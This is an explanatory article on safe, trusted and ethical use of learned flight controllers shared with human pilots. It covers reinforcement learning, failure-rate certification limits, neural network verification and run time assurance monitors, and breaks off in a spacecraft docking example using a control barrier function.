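# Safe, trusted and ethical use of AI that shares flight control with people

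## What does it mean for a person and an AI to share control of an aircraft?

Flight control is the continuous choice of commands sent to control surfaces, engines or thrusters to determine how an aircraft or spacecraft moves. Pilots have shared this work with autopilots for about a century. Engineers train some newer controllers, often by trial and error, instead of writing out their rules. These controllers have already flown drones and full-size test aircraft, with a person supervising or ready to take over. A person and an AI system form a human-AI team when they divide the tasks of controlling one or more vehicles.

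Hobbs and Li (2023), two researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argue in their primer *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that designing an AI that is itself safe, trusted and ethical may be practically impossible, but that designing one for safe, trusted and ethical use is possible and necessary. Kerianne Hobbs, then the laboratory's Safe Autonomy Lead, now leads research on space vehicle autonomy and trust at The Aerospace Corporation, according to the author notes in Hobbs, Bycroft and colleagues (2026), *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*.

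### The control loop

Every controller, human or machine, works in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's state, which is the set of variables that describe its motion, such as position, speed and the angles of pitch and roll. The controller compares that state with the desired state and chooses a command. Actuators then move the control surfaces or change the thrust, the aircraft responds, and the sensors measure again. Sensors seldom capture the whole state, so the controller often has to work from an estimate.

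A conventional autopilot chooses its commands with a control law, a formula that engineers wrote. A very simple law for holding altitude might read:

elevator command = k₁ × (target altitude − measured altitude) − k₂ × climb rate

The first term raises the nose when the aircraft is too low. The second counteracts the first as the aircraft climbs, so that it does not overshoot the target. Engineers choose the constants k₁ and k₂ and can calculate the aircraft's response from the equations of motion. Anyone who reads the formula can see why the elevator moved. A real autopilot contains many such control laws, with logic for switching between them, but each law has a stated purpose.

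A learned controller replaces the formula with a trained function, usually a neural network. The network is made of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In flight, it turns measurements into a command, as the control law does. The network can be small. The one in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) has two inner layers of 256 and 128 units and computes each command in a single pass. A controller can also be part learned and part conventional. In the same design, a conventional control law runs alongside the network, and a safety filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces can move.

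Engineers normally freeze a learned controller's weights before the aircraft flies, so it applies the same function on every flight. Controllers that keep adapting in flight have had more problems. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reviews NASA's tests of one such controller, which ran from 2006 into 2008. When control surfaces had faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch response to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other. In 2009, NASA started a follow-on project that put more emphasis on validating adaptive controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft in Europe, issued machine-learning guidance in March 2024 that covers only models frozen at the time of approval.

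### Learning by trial and error

Engineers train some learned controllers on worked examples. For instance, they can train a network to reproduce a large table of precomputed collision-avoidance advice. In reinforcement learning, the system instead learns by practising, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to more reward more likely.

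Control engineers find much of this familiar. Hobbs and Li match terms from the two vocabularies, and the table lists each pair with a plain meaning.

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | Meaning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Environment | The aircraft and the air around it |
| State | State | Position, speed, attitude and so on |
| Measurement | Observation | What the sensors report |
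| Controller | Agent | The part that chooses commands |
| Control law | Policy | The function from measurements to commands |
| Control input | Action | The command itself |
| Cost function | Reward function | The score that defines good flying |

Optimal control, the branch of control theory closest to reinforcement learning, looks for the control law that gives the lowest total cost over a flight. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that gives the highest expected total reward. If the reward is the cost with a minus sign, the two goals are the same. The main difference is that optimal control typically calculates the control law from a mathematical model of the aircraft, while reinforcement learning improves its policy over many trial flights.

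A racing drone should finish a lap quickly, but lap time is hard to use as a training reward because it is known only at the end of the lap, too late to help the system tell a good turn from a bad one. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore rewarded progress along the track instead. The resulting policy flew close to the fastest possible trajectories and coped with large changes to the track, but it lacked the performance guarantees of conventional trajectory optimisation. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that in June 2022 a policy trained by reinforcement learning beat all three champion human pilots it raced in a Zurich flight arena. The humans had a week to practise on the track. The policy had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system and a shorter delay between sensing and acting, so part of the win was due to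 its sensors and electronics.

A trained policy can also behave in ways that nobody designed. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small winged drone learned to fly through a target in training runs that ended when it got there. Real flights continued past that point. In three of six flights against a stationary virtual target, the drone flew through the target and then turned hard to bring it back into view, because the policy was still steering towards the target in a situation its training had not covered.

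### Why a readable network is still a black box

Engineers call a system a white box if they fully know its inner workings, a grey box if they know them in part, and a black box if they can see only what goes in and what comes out. The owner of a neural network can print every weight, so it looks at first like a white box, but the manoeuvring controller with layers of 256 and 128 units has 256 × 128 = 32,768 weights between those two layers alone.

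An engineer can learn very little from the printout, however. In the altitude law above, k₁ has a meaning, and an engineer can say what doubling it would do. No single weight in the network has a meaning like "do not stall", because the network's response to a stall depends on thousands of weights acting together, and their combined effect changes with the inputs. Engineers can test the network in as many flight conditions as they like and still not know, in general, what it will do in the next one. Hobbs and Li therefore treat a trained network as effectively a black box to a human user. They put the human pilot in the same category, since nobody can verify a pilot by inspecting their internal workings either.

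### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way to describe the person's share is by position relative to the decision loop.

With a *human in the loop*, the AI takes no action until a person approves it. In route planning, for example, the software proposes a new trajectory, and the aircraft follows it only after the pilot has reviewed and accepted it.

With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches, gives guidance and can step in. The interception drone flew this way. Its policy chose the commands, and a pilot on the ground could disengage the policy by switching the aircraft to a stabilised flight mode.

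With a *human out of the loop*, the AI observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. Hobbs and Li think this can be appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible. One example is a spacecraft holding position near an asteroid, a task for which researchers have trained controllers. If the asteroid is as far from Earth as the Sun is, a radio signal takes more than eight minutes each way, so an operator's correction would reach the spacecraft more than 16 minutes after it began to drift.

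The time available for a decision largely determines whether a person can be in the loop. The interception policy was trained at 40 to 50 commands a second, or one every 20 to 25 milliseconds. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on, and longer to judge whether a command is wise, so at least eight commands would go by before the first approval. A person can't be in the loop for decisions at that pace, but could easily approve the target beforehand. The three terms therefore describe individual decisions better than whole aircraft, and one flight can involve all three.

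A pilot on the loop also has limited time to intervene. In two of the drone's six flights at the stationary target, the pilot switched modes just before the drone reached it. This stopped the learned controller, but the onboard video showed the drone still going through the target, with no input from the pilot's sticks. The target was virtual, and no harm was done.

EASA classifies aviation AI on a related scale that runs from background data processing to operation without a person. The table condenses the version that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

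| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1: Augmentation and assistance | Supports the person's information, analysis or decisions | Decides |
| 2: Cooperation or collaboration | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees |
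| 3: Advanced automation | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

EASA's 2024 guidance gives flight examples for its levels of AI. A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is at Level 1. A system that continues or breaks off an automatic landing, while the pilot can still overrule it, is at Level 2, as is a virtual co-pilot that divides tasks with a human pilot during the flight. Level 3 begins where a person can override the system only when safety requires it, as when one operator watches a fleet of drones and ends a single drone's flight after an alert. These levels correspond only roughly to having a person in, on or out of the loop. Each system has one permanent level, set by the most authority it can ever hold, even if it uses less during parts of a flight.

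In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that for the first time covers Level 3, at the upper end of the scale, and reinforcement learning. In a conference paper, the agency also cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a clear and workable role, with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

### Safety, trust and ethics

Hobbs and Li define safety as freedom from harm during operations, and trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty. They define ethics as the rules that societies and cultures create to govern the moral and just use of technology. These are separate properties, though everyday talk about "responsible AI" tends not to distinguish them. A crew may distrust a system that would have kept them safe, and a reliable aircraft that its pilots trust may fly an unethical mission.

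Hobbs and Li call safety, trust and ethical use emergent properties of the human-AI team, meaning characteristics that something gains as part of a larger system. Their primer gives little argument for this, but most of the reasoning follows from the definitions. Whether a controller causes harm depends on where it flies and on what the person does when it goes wrong. The hard turn after the target, for example, is a hazard in a busy circuit but not over an empty field. Trust depends on the person as well as the software, so two pilots may trust identical software to very different degrees. Rules about just use apply to what people do with a machine. An interception policy with the same weights could be used to stop a drone that had strayed towards an airport or to attack an aircraft with people aboard.

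Their first example is from chess. By their account, an amateur team with three fairly weak laptops won a 2005 tournament for teams of humans and computers, against stronger players and stronger programs, after practising enough with the software to learn its flaws. Winning at chess is very different from flying safely, but the example shows that rating a team's members separately can fail to predict how well they perform together.

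The idea suits trust and ethics better than it suits safety. Engineers build some safety into individual parts. For example, a limiter that stops a control surface from moving too far works the same way whoever is flying. Hobbs and Li partly concede this. They report a debate over whether designers can build trust or ethics into a system, but general agreement that safety has to be a design criterion. An operation with safe parts can still be unsafe if the person misunderstands them or stops paying attention.

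### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft electronics must keep catastrophic faults to the order of one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large transport aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects it to occur in the combined operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

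The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all such causes together. It proved impractical to check this total one hazard at a time, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of 10⁻⁹.

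The benchmark therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate. A manufacturer also cannot show compliance by calculation alone. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely it is calculated to be, and a low calculated probability counts for little if experience shows that the failure does happen.

For a learned controller, the harder problem is deciding what to put into the calculation. The probabilities describe hardware, which breaks at random. EASA notes that engineers do not normally assign a failure rate to software. They rely instead on a disciplined development process to keep errors out. A trained network does not wear out as hardware does, and it has no hand-written rules for that process to check.

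## Why might safe use be easier to achieve than a safe AI?

Hobbs and Li base their case for designing for safe use on the claim that a safe, trusted and ethical AI may be practically impossible. They assert this without proving it. Several arguments support the claim, some much stronger than others.

### The arguments behind the thesis

One argument, from Hobbs and Li, is that calling an AI ethical treats it as a person and creates expectations that a machine cannot meet. In research they cite, owners of robot vacuum cleaners gave the machines names and put up with more odd behaviour from them. That tolerance would be a bad attitude to bring to a flight controller. The objection is weaker against the word "trustworthy", because climbers call a rope trustworthy without supposing that it has a character. Designers can also build some ethical rules into a controller, such as a boundary that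 keeps a drone away from a hospital, whether or not anyone thinks of the drone as moral.

Another argument treats safety as a property of the whole human-AI team. If only teams can be safe, an AI cannot be safe on its own, whatever anyone later proves about its network. This makes part of the thesis true by definition, so it does not help an engineer decide whether to spend the next year improving the network or the cockpit.

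Incomplete specifications are a more practical difficulty. Designers have to state what they want as a reward function or logical rules, and training doesn't cover anything they leave out. The interception drone turned hard after flying through its target because its training had always stopped at that point. Conventional software has the same weakness. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in data on the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), so even code that implemented the algorithm perfectly would have failed.

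The remaining argument is that engineers cannot yet prove enough about how a network behaves. Hobbs and Li present this as a limit of current technology. Until that changes, they expect certification will most likely depend on a simple monitor that can override an unproven controller. Evidence can overturn this argument, unlike the argument from definitions.

### How safety, trust and ethics come apart

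Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, briefly takes control of a fighter jet to stop it from hitting the ground. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. But in a study they cite on pilots' trust, one pilot said that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. This is only one pilot's prediction, but it shows how a safe system could lose its users. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so the fragile trust was not caused by neural networks.

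People trusted the Boeing 737 MAX 8, but it wasn't safe. Airlines and crews relied on the aircraft until two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The pilots had trusted the aircraft without knowing an important part of how it worked. Hobbs and Li, citing US accident investigators, count poor crew training and the withholding of information from crews among the main failures.

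Use can be ethical without being safe or trusted. Suppose a relief agency sends an untested drone to deliver blood to a flooded village because every other route is closed. The purpose is good, but the drone may well crash and the local pilots don't trust it. This combination is less stable than the others because once the agency knows that the drone endangers people along its route, most rules about ethical use would forbid the flight, however good its purpose.

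### How long a test would have to last

The obvious way to find out whether a controller is safe enough is to fly it and count the failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A run with no failures is good evidence against any failure rate that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting that chance, e^(−λT), to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so after T hours with no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T. The table applies this rule to the limits for civil aircraft and, for comparison, to a much looser limit.

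| Limit on failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (for comparison) | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated an even longer time, 1.14 million years. This is the average wait for a single failure under the stricter limit they assumed, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

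Fixing faults as they appear does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of software improvement to data from an experimental program. Under this model, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, so those that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours logged before it become weaker evidence. Retraining a network may alter every weight, which is a much bigger change than most repairs.

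Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no earlier opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. By their calculation, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer must already have seen a billion without a failure. Good evidence from other sources would justify more confidence before the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from that evidence and very little from the test.

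The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in its entire working life, only about a thirtieth of the failure-free hours that the test requires.

Simulation can shorten this testing more than researchers could allow for in the 1993 papers. Ten thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would log three billion hours in about four months. But the simulated flights must have the same mix of weather, traffic, faults and pilot behaviour as real ones, which Littlewood and Strigini make a condition of any prediction from tests. If the simulator leaves out a certain kind of gust or sensor fault, even three billion hours of testing won't show how the system responds to it.

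Conventional flight software cannot pass such a test either, but its development process provides other evidence, much of which is unavailable for a learned controller.

### A modest controller with a very good monitor

The monitor that Hobbs and Li favour offers a way round the testing problem. Suppose that a learned controller makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 hours, and that the monitor misses only one such error in a million. Then

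10⁻³ errors per hour × 10⁻⁶ misses per error = 10⁻⁹ uncorrected errors per hour

Engineers could test the controller and the monitor separately. The controller would need about 3,000 failure-free hours of flying, or four months. By the same rule, the monitor would have to catch about three million staged errors in a row, which is practical in simulation. Together, these tests would replace 340,000 years of flying. Each result would carry a 5% risk of being wrong, so engineers could be at least 90% confident in both.

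The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The monitor must catch the controller's real errors at least as reliably as it catches staged ones. Suppose one controller error in 1,000 comes from a bad sensor reading that also misleads the monitor. Those shared errors alone would get through once in a million hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶), making the pair a thousand times worse than calculated. Separate tests of the controller and the monitor could both go perfectly without revealing this shared weakness.

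In a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For example, a cluttered radar picture could be hard for both a controller and a monitor, even if they share no code.

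Testing cannot show whether two programs fail independently, because joint failures are so rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

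Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid part of the problem. Littlewood's idea grew out of work on Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has a complex shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one beside it. Nobody could plausibly call the complex system free of faults, but the simple one might be. Whether it contains a design fault is a fixed fact and does not vary from one emergency to the next. If it has none, it always works. If it has one, a pessimist can assume that it fails whenever the complex system does. The chance of a double failure is then at most

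(chance that the complex system fails) × (chance that the simple one has a fault)

The calculation no longer assumes that the two systems fail independently, but it does need an estimate of the chance that the monitor has a hidden fault. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the method, suggests that an assessor might defend a figure of about one in 1,000. For the learned controller above, that would mean at most one uncorrected error in a million hours, which is a thousand times the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To meet the target, the assessor would have to be 99.9999% sure that the monitor was flawless.

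The chapter's example also includes failures from shared causes, such as a requirement that both design teams misread. The British nuclear industry does not let anyone claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ for these failures. If each of the two channels has a failure probability of 10⁻³, the chance that both fail independently adds only 10⁻⁶, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Shared causes account for about nine-tenths of that total, so improving either channel hardly changes it.

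### Can engineers prove that a network is safe?

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range. If such proofs worked for flight controllers, the claim of practical impossibility would be much weaker.

Researchers have tried hardest with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. To save space, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table. Each network takes in five numbers about the two aircraft, passes them through 300 units and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either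 side.

Every unit in these networks passes on its input if that is positive and gives zero otherwise. If we know which units are "on", the whole network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. They used it to check properties such as "when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises clear of conflict". Some checks took days and others never finished.

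The same work showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, though, and many useful cases are easier. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic, as a general rule, when it concludes that exact verification is impractical for networks of more than a few thousand units.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 of the standard ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The winning program also settled all 18 checks on VGG16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million weights, although each check covered only small changes to a single picture. The best program settled only 38 of the 60 image checks that the organisers included for their difficulty.

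Of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, 139 held and 47 did not. For each of the 47, the programs produced an input on which a network broke the rule. Ordinary testing might never have found these inputs. Researchers can also measure how serious a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method for calculating upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule.

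The proofs depend on software that can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 programs, including the overall winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to supply a proof that others can check.

### From one safe answer to a safe flight

More fundamentally, most of these checks cover only a single decision. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole control loop stays safe over time. Each piece of advice may satisfy every rule while the sequence leads the aircraft into a position with no safe way out. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) demonstrates this problem with the early networks. In one encounter it traces, the networks repeatedly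 advise a weak right turn, then a strong one, and the aircraft still come too close.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a way to prove that a neural network controller is safe for the whole flight. The method starts with a safe envelope, a rule that defines which commands are acceptable in each situation, and a proof that following this rule keeps the system safe forever. In the paper's simplest example, one car follows another. The envelope always permits full braking, but it permits acceleration only if the car would still have room to brake afterwards. The researchers then check that the network never chooses a command outside the envelope. If it never does, the proof also applies to the network.

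When applied to networks for vertical collision avoidance, the method proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, it mapped every region where the network could choose an unsafe command. The same envelope could serve as a monitor during flight. Verification and monitoring can therefore use the same rule, with verification applying it to all situations before take-off and monitoring applying it to each situation as it arises.

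Small control problems have become manageable too. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition was to determine whether a system that starts in a safe region can ever leave it, given both the controller and the physics. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs solved all 12 checks. The systems had between two and six state variables, whereas a rigid aircraft needs 12 state variables just to describe its position, speed, attitude and rotation.

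Christensen and colleagues took a different approach with simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. They compared a trained network with the original table at every point on a grid and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if the list has no entry. The best networks got at least 97% of the points right, and the list corrected the rest. For horizontal avoidance, the network and list together were nearly a thousand times smaller than the table.

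On the grid, this AI component matches its specification exactly, so a provably correct component can sometimes be built. But the guarantee does not cover the gaps between grid points, and the horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. The method also needs a table of correct answers. Engineers who train a controller by trial and error usually do so because they have no such table.

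### The case for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want to extend proofs to AI systems of every kind. Their programme, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The car example of Teuber and colleagues has all three on a small scale. Equations of motion describe the world, the specification is that the cars never touch, and the verifier checks the network against the envelope.

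The programme is the most direct challenge to the thesis, because it would make a strong guarantee part of the AI's design. Its weak point is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out for ordinary software. Bridge builders allow for such differences by adding extra strength, but software has no clear equivalent. For an aircraft, the description would have to include ice, worn actuators and faulty sensors, and for a human-AI team it would also need a model of the pilot.

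In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that qualified. Single-step collision advice from a 300-unit network is now a good candidate. A controller that flies a whole mission with a pilot is far from qualifying, mainly because nobody has a complete specification for it. The thesis is therefore too strong for small components with clear rules, but much more convincing for the whole job of flying.

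### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

An older objection to relying on monitors and careful users comes from safety engineers, who prefer to remove a hazard altogether. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, put the idea in the title of a 1978 paper, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce it through the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. The standard's probability scale, which Hobbs and Li reproduce, has a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated.

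In this ranking, a monitor is a safety device, and an attentive, well-trained pilot comes near the bottom. A network proven never to give a certain kind of dangerous advice would rank higher, because that hazard no longer exists within the terms of the proof. Designing for safe use can therefore look like the second-best option.

Decisions about use can also remove hazards, often with less effort than changing the network. A test team can fly an unproven controller over an empty range with nobody aboard. Designers can let a learned system suggest routes but give it no connection to the control surfaces. A controller with no link to the weapons cannot release one, whatever its weights are. These restrictions also reduce what the AI can do.

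Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, apply similar reasoning to flight computers in general. They argue that engineers can verify a system rigorously only if they design it for that purpose, with few interacting parts and failures that are simple to model. This suggests that engineers building a learned controller should first reduce what it is allowed to affect, then prove what they can about it, leaving as little as possible for the monitor and the pilot to handle.

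### What the monitor and the pilot inherit

Designing for safe use moves much of the problem to the monitor. This can help because the monitor's task may be far simpler than the controller's. For example, "stay at least 150 metres above the terrain" is much easier to specify and check than "fly a good approach". This approach helps most when instruments can measure the hazard directly and the aircraft still has a safe manoeuvre available.

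Safe use has less of an advantage over a safe AI when the hazard is hard to define or detect. Suppose a learned system uses a camera to decide whether a runway is clear. A monitor that checked its answer would have to recognise vehicles, people and debris in the same conditions, and might need a second network as complicated as the first. A monitor also cannot decide whether a mission is just. Shared sensors are a further weakness. Littlewood and Rushby cite the A330 accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has diverse backups.

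The pilot must handle whatever the monitor cannot. If the controller made one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the pilot caught 99 of every 100, then without a monitor one would get through every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. The pilot's misses would not be independent of the controller's errors, since fog that obscures a camera's view also hides the ground from the pilot. Pilots would also get little practice, because one who flies 80 hours a month would face a dangerous error about once a year, without knowing on which flight it would come.

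## How can a simple monitor keep an unproven controller within safe limits?

In run time assurance, a simple, verified monitor overrides an unproven controller whenever a command would take the vehicle too close to a safety limit. Auto GCAS works this way, with the human pilot as the unproven controller. The monitor's main task is to determine which situations the vehicle can still recover from.

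### From proposed command to actual command

In the tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the monitor adds an extra stage to the ordinary control loop, after the controller has proposed a command and before the actuators receive it:

1. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the proposed command would produce.
2. If the vehicle would still have a safe way out of that state, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
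3. If it would not, the monitor alters the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller.

The monitor uses only the measured state and the proposed command, so it works the same way whether the command came from a person, a formula or a neural network. Engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, and a more complicated network does not make the monitor harder to verify.

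The difficult part is working out which states are safe. A spacecraft one metre from a space station and closing at 4 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but small thrusters cannot stop it in time. Engineers therefore distinguish the permitted states, in which the vehicle is not currently breaking a rule, from the safe set, which contains only the permitted states from which some manoeuvre will keep it from ever breaking one. The monitor has to act while the vehicle is still in the safe set.

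Engineers can often find a formula for a simple vehicle's safe set before the flight, which leaves the monitor only a quick calculation. If the vehicle is complicated, they may find no formula, or only one so cautious that it rules out a lot of useful flying. The monitor can instead simulate its backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It counts the state as safe if the simulated manoeuvre breaks no rule and ends with the vehicle doing something it can continue indefinitely, such as hovering for a multirotor drone, circling for a fixed-wing aircraft, or drifting in a parking orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation handles changing surroundings better than a formula but needs more computing power, and longer forecasts are more sensitive to sensor noise and model errors.

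### Switching to a backup

The oldest of these designs, Simplex, switches between two controllers. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace its use in aerospace to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The unproven controller normally flies the vehicle. When the monitor predicts that the next command would take the vehicle out of the safe set, it switches to a backup controller, which may simply brake as hard as possible. The backup performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly and people can easily predict what it will do.

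Designers also have to decide when the unproven controller gets control back. An *unlatched* switch returns control as soon as the danger passes. The controller may then repeat the same dangerous command, so control flips rapidly back and forth. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out actuators. A *latched* switch leaves the backup in control until the vehicle meets a stated condition, such as being well clear of the obstacle, or until a person has looked into the problem.

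The backup can itself be unproven if the monitor simulates its manoeuvres during the flight, because the safety guarantee then depends on the monitor's check and not on the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which the backup is a complicated planner that proposes escape routes. The monitor checks each route and stores the latest one that passes. If the planner later fails to find a new route, the vehicle follows the stored one to its safe endpoint.

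### Changing the command as little as possible

The main alternative to switching is a filter that alters the proposed command only as much as safety requires. It needs a function h that turns the vehicle's state into a single number, the safety margin. The safe set is every state with

h ≥ 0

and its boundary is where h = 0. To keep the vehicle inside, it is enough in theory to make sure that h is not falling whenever it equals zero. But a computer checks the state only at intervals, so the vehicle could be just inside the boundary at one check and outside it at the next. The filter therefore applies a condition throughout the safe set:

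dh/dt ≥ −k h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and k is a positive constant that the designers choose. The condition lets a large margin shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. If the margin shrinks as fast as the condition permits, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it. At that rate, with k = 0.1 per second, the margin halves about every seven seconds.

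If the vehicle always has some command available that satisfies this condition, h is a *control barrier function*. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −k h, with u within the limits of the actuators

Here, u is the command the vehicle receives. The filter leaves the proposed command unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise sends the closest command that does. For many vehicles, dh/dt changes in direct proportion to any change in the command. Finding the closest command is then a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve routinely.

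### A worked docking example

Suppose that a 12-kilogram spacecraft is approaching another in a straight line, with a thruster that can push it forwards or backwards with a force of 1 newton. Its greatest acceleration or braking is a = 1/12 m/s², or about 0.083 m/s². Let d be the distance to the target and v the closing speed, and ignore the effects of orbital motion. Braking fully from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), so a natural safety margin is the distance left over:

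h = d − v²/(2a)

Let u be the acceleration towards the target, negative when the spacecraft brakes. The distance shrinks at a rate of v, while the stopping distance grows at a rate of (v/a)u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u

Putting this into the filter's condition and rearranging gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

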